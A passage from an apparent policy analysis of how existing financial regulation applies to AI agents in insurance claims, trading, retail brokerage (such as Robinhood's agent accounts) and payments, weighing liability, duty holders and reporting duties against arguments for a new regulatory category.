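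An added duty could require the insurer to recheck a random sample of claims and report a large rise in errors. If the agent wrongly pays 0.5% of claims, a sample of 600 should contain about 3 wrong payments. If a model update raises the rate to 5%, a sample of the same size should contain about 30. Staff would notice the increase within a day, without knowing anything about the model. The duty could apply to all automated claims decisions, including those made by older programs.

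### The trading firm's agent

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading fit this agent well. The firm holds the duties, its orders pass through a gateway, and the main trigger is a program's decision about an order rather than a malfunction. The US trigger for spoofing is weaker because it depends on a person's intent.

The answer is clearly "no" for harm across firms. The Mills review recommends that the FCA map which firms depend on the same models, watch for correlations between firms and test how their systems behave together. It also recommends that the FCA use AI for this work.

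The test doesn't show which market-wide measure a supervisor should choose. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, price bands barely reduced a crash, while a freeze on agents' new orders nearly prevented it. A "no" also doesn't guarantee that a remedy exists. Programs that learn to collude fail the test on both the trigger and the reporting, but nobody yet knows how to write a trigger that would catch them without also catching ordinary trading.

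### A retail customer's own agent

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could let AI agents trade shares for them. The agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The customer chooses the agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and connects it through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests, for example, telling the agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by at least 2% in a day.

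Finder reports that customers have opened about 200,000 of these accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $8,000 per account. Agents can now also trade options and cryptocurrencies.

The customer authorises the agent once, when opening the account. After that, the customer must approve each trade unless they choose to let the agent trade without asking.

*Liability.* Robinhood's terms make the customer bear the losses. In May, Robinhood (2026) stated that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. It also warned that AI-driven strategies may be hard to stop in real time.

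Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, asked industry figures whether this will hold. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, thinks customers are as responsible for an agent's trades as if they had made the trades themselves. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou expects responsibility to move towards whoever has the capability and control to prevent harm. She thinks the first issue in a lawsuit may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including the original instruction, the version of the agent and the broker's controls.

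It is unclear who the duty-holder is here because the customer controls the instructions, the AI company controls the model, and the broker controls the gateway. Only the broker is sure to have duties under financial law. Its contract with the customer can settle which of them bears a loss, but can't cancel the broker's duties to regulators. For shares, the Market Access Rule binds whichever broker gives the order access to the exchange, but the rule probably doesn't cover most cryptocurrency trades.

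Under EU law, the agent may well be doing algorithmic trading, but the duties fall on investment firms, and the customer isn't one. An ordinary online brokerage account generally doesn't count as direct electronic access either, so the stricter duties for firms that provide such access may not apply. The activity would then fall within the category without anyone being clearly bound by its main duties. ESMA could fix this with guidance on what brokers must do when they invite agents to connect.

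The broker's controls should stop an order that is far too large, but they won't stop an agent that misreads "keep my savings safe" and spends the whole balance on one risky share in small orders. US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but here the broker recommends nothing.

The separate account limits how much money an agent can lose, but not what data it can disclose. According to Robinhood, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including the ones it can't trade in. An added duty could make narrow data access the default.

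Harm could also spread between brokers. Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and trading platforms with such connections allow Claude. The trading so far is tiny compared with the US share market, which handles hundreds of billions of dollars a day, but it could still move a small company's share price.

Reporting would be easy to improve. FINRA's 2026 supervisory report treats agents as a new risk area and recommends that brokers track what the agents do, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. A broker that keeps agents in separate accounts already knows which trades they made, so it could report the totals at little cost.

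### A shopping and payment agent

Suppose a technology company sells an assistant that orders groceries, books trains and pays for them. Such payments are already common in China, where Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026, according to Mills. Mastercard and Visa are running pilots.

*Authorisation.* The customer's bank is regulated but controls only the payment, while the technology company controls the agent. Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the company may need the FCA's permission in the UK once its agent moves from giving information to acting. If the company needs an existing type of licence, it is a duty holder and no new category is needed.

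An assistant that only recommends a savings account, and leaves the customer to open it, may not need permission even if most customers follow its recommendation. In research for the Mills review, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and few realised that the formal routes to compensation wouldn't apply. The review recommended that the FCA consider examining these tools within three to six months of July 2026. The FCA could then ask the government to change which activities need permission.

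UK rules on consent to payments assume that a person approves each one. The rules for open banking, which lets customers give other companies access to their bank accounts, require somebody to click "approve". But a customer may set an AI agent's limits today, and the agent may pay a shop three weeks later. The bank then has to know whether the customer delegated that payment to the agent.

Mills points out that the UK has no standard way to delegate authority to an agent, no official agent identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. As a result, a bank may be unable to tell a genuine agent from an impostor. Card networks and technology companies are building their own identity systems, but these don't work with each other, and regulators see only what the companies choose to disclose.

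Existing rules can leave it unclear who is liable for a payment made by an AI agent. A UK bank must generally refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, but if an agent told to refill the fridge buys £400 of wine, it is unclear whether the payment was unauthorised or just unwelcome. In the US, a consumer who gives a debit card to another person is generally liable for that person's payments until the consumer tells the bank to stop them, but an AI agent may not count as a person.

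Mills expects that a firm unsure who would legally bear a loss will ask the customer to confirm every step. These confirmations would restore the control point, but the customer would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

For now, most of the harm would stay between one customer and a few companies, but that could change if agents also managed savings. If 2 million people let agents move £5,000 each to whichever bank paid the most interest, one bank's better offer could attract up to £10 billion. Mills treats such constant movement of money as possible in theory.

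The review recommends building a framework on existing rules instead of creating a new regime. An agent would need valid instructions, a link to the customer's identity, and a mandate that firms can verify and the customer can revoke. In October the FCA was planning a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Mills prefers to develop the standards as part of Open Finance, a UK plan for customers to share more of their financial data, but concedes that agents may spread faster than Open Finance.

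These added duties would suit an agent whose provider already needs a licence, but they wouldn't apply to a company that carries out no regulated activity, even if its assistant steers large sums of money. The government could widen the definition of an existing regulated activity, such as financial advice, to include what the assistant does. If that would also cover newspapers and search engines, a separate category for companies that supply financial agents to consumers would be better.

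### Objections from both sides

UK Finance (2025), a trade body for banks and other financial firms, argued that regulators shouldn't introduce further rules prematurely and should target specific points of genuine uncertainty. A critic who shares this view could say that the test is tilted towards new rules, because one "no" out of five is enough. Even if each answer had an independent 80% chance of being yes, few agents would pass:

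0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

One good objection is that an imaginative official could nearly always find some harm that no report would show. A supervisor should meet it by comparing the agent with what it replaced. If people used to make more mistakes than the agent does, a missing trigger is a poor reason to add a duty. Guidance is also enough to settle many unclear answers. The firms and other respondents that Mills consulted wanted to know how the current system applies, and didn't ask for a different one.

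A supporter of a separate category would object that a duty holder is too easy to find under this test, since a bank or broker is nearly always involved. The UK's four digital regulators agree that agents do not fall outside existing regimes, according to Financial Institutions News. But an agent can come under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once, and Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* says this overlap exposes gaps that sector-based rules weren't built to address. As with the bank's loan agent, every regulator could answer yes to the test while none is responsible for the whole agent.

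The duty holder may also lack real control. Mills expects this problem to begin for the UK's senior managers once people only approve or observe what AI does. The test partly allows for this because it requires someone *able* to control the agent. If the responsible manager can't, the test is not met, and the supervisor could forbid the firm from giving the agent that much freedom.

The critic's argument about duplication is stronger. The claims agent, the broker's customers and the shopping assistant all need similar limits, records and reports. If lawmakers write the same duties into the rules for insurers, brokers and payment firms, one shared category could be simpler and leave fewer gaps. It could cover any software with permission to move other people's money, whether or not it uses AI.
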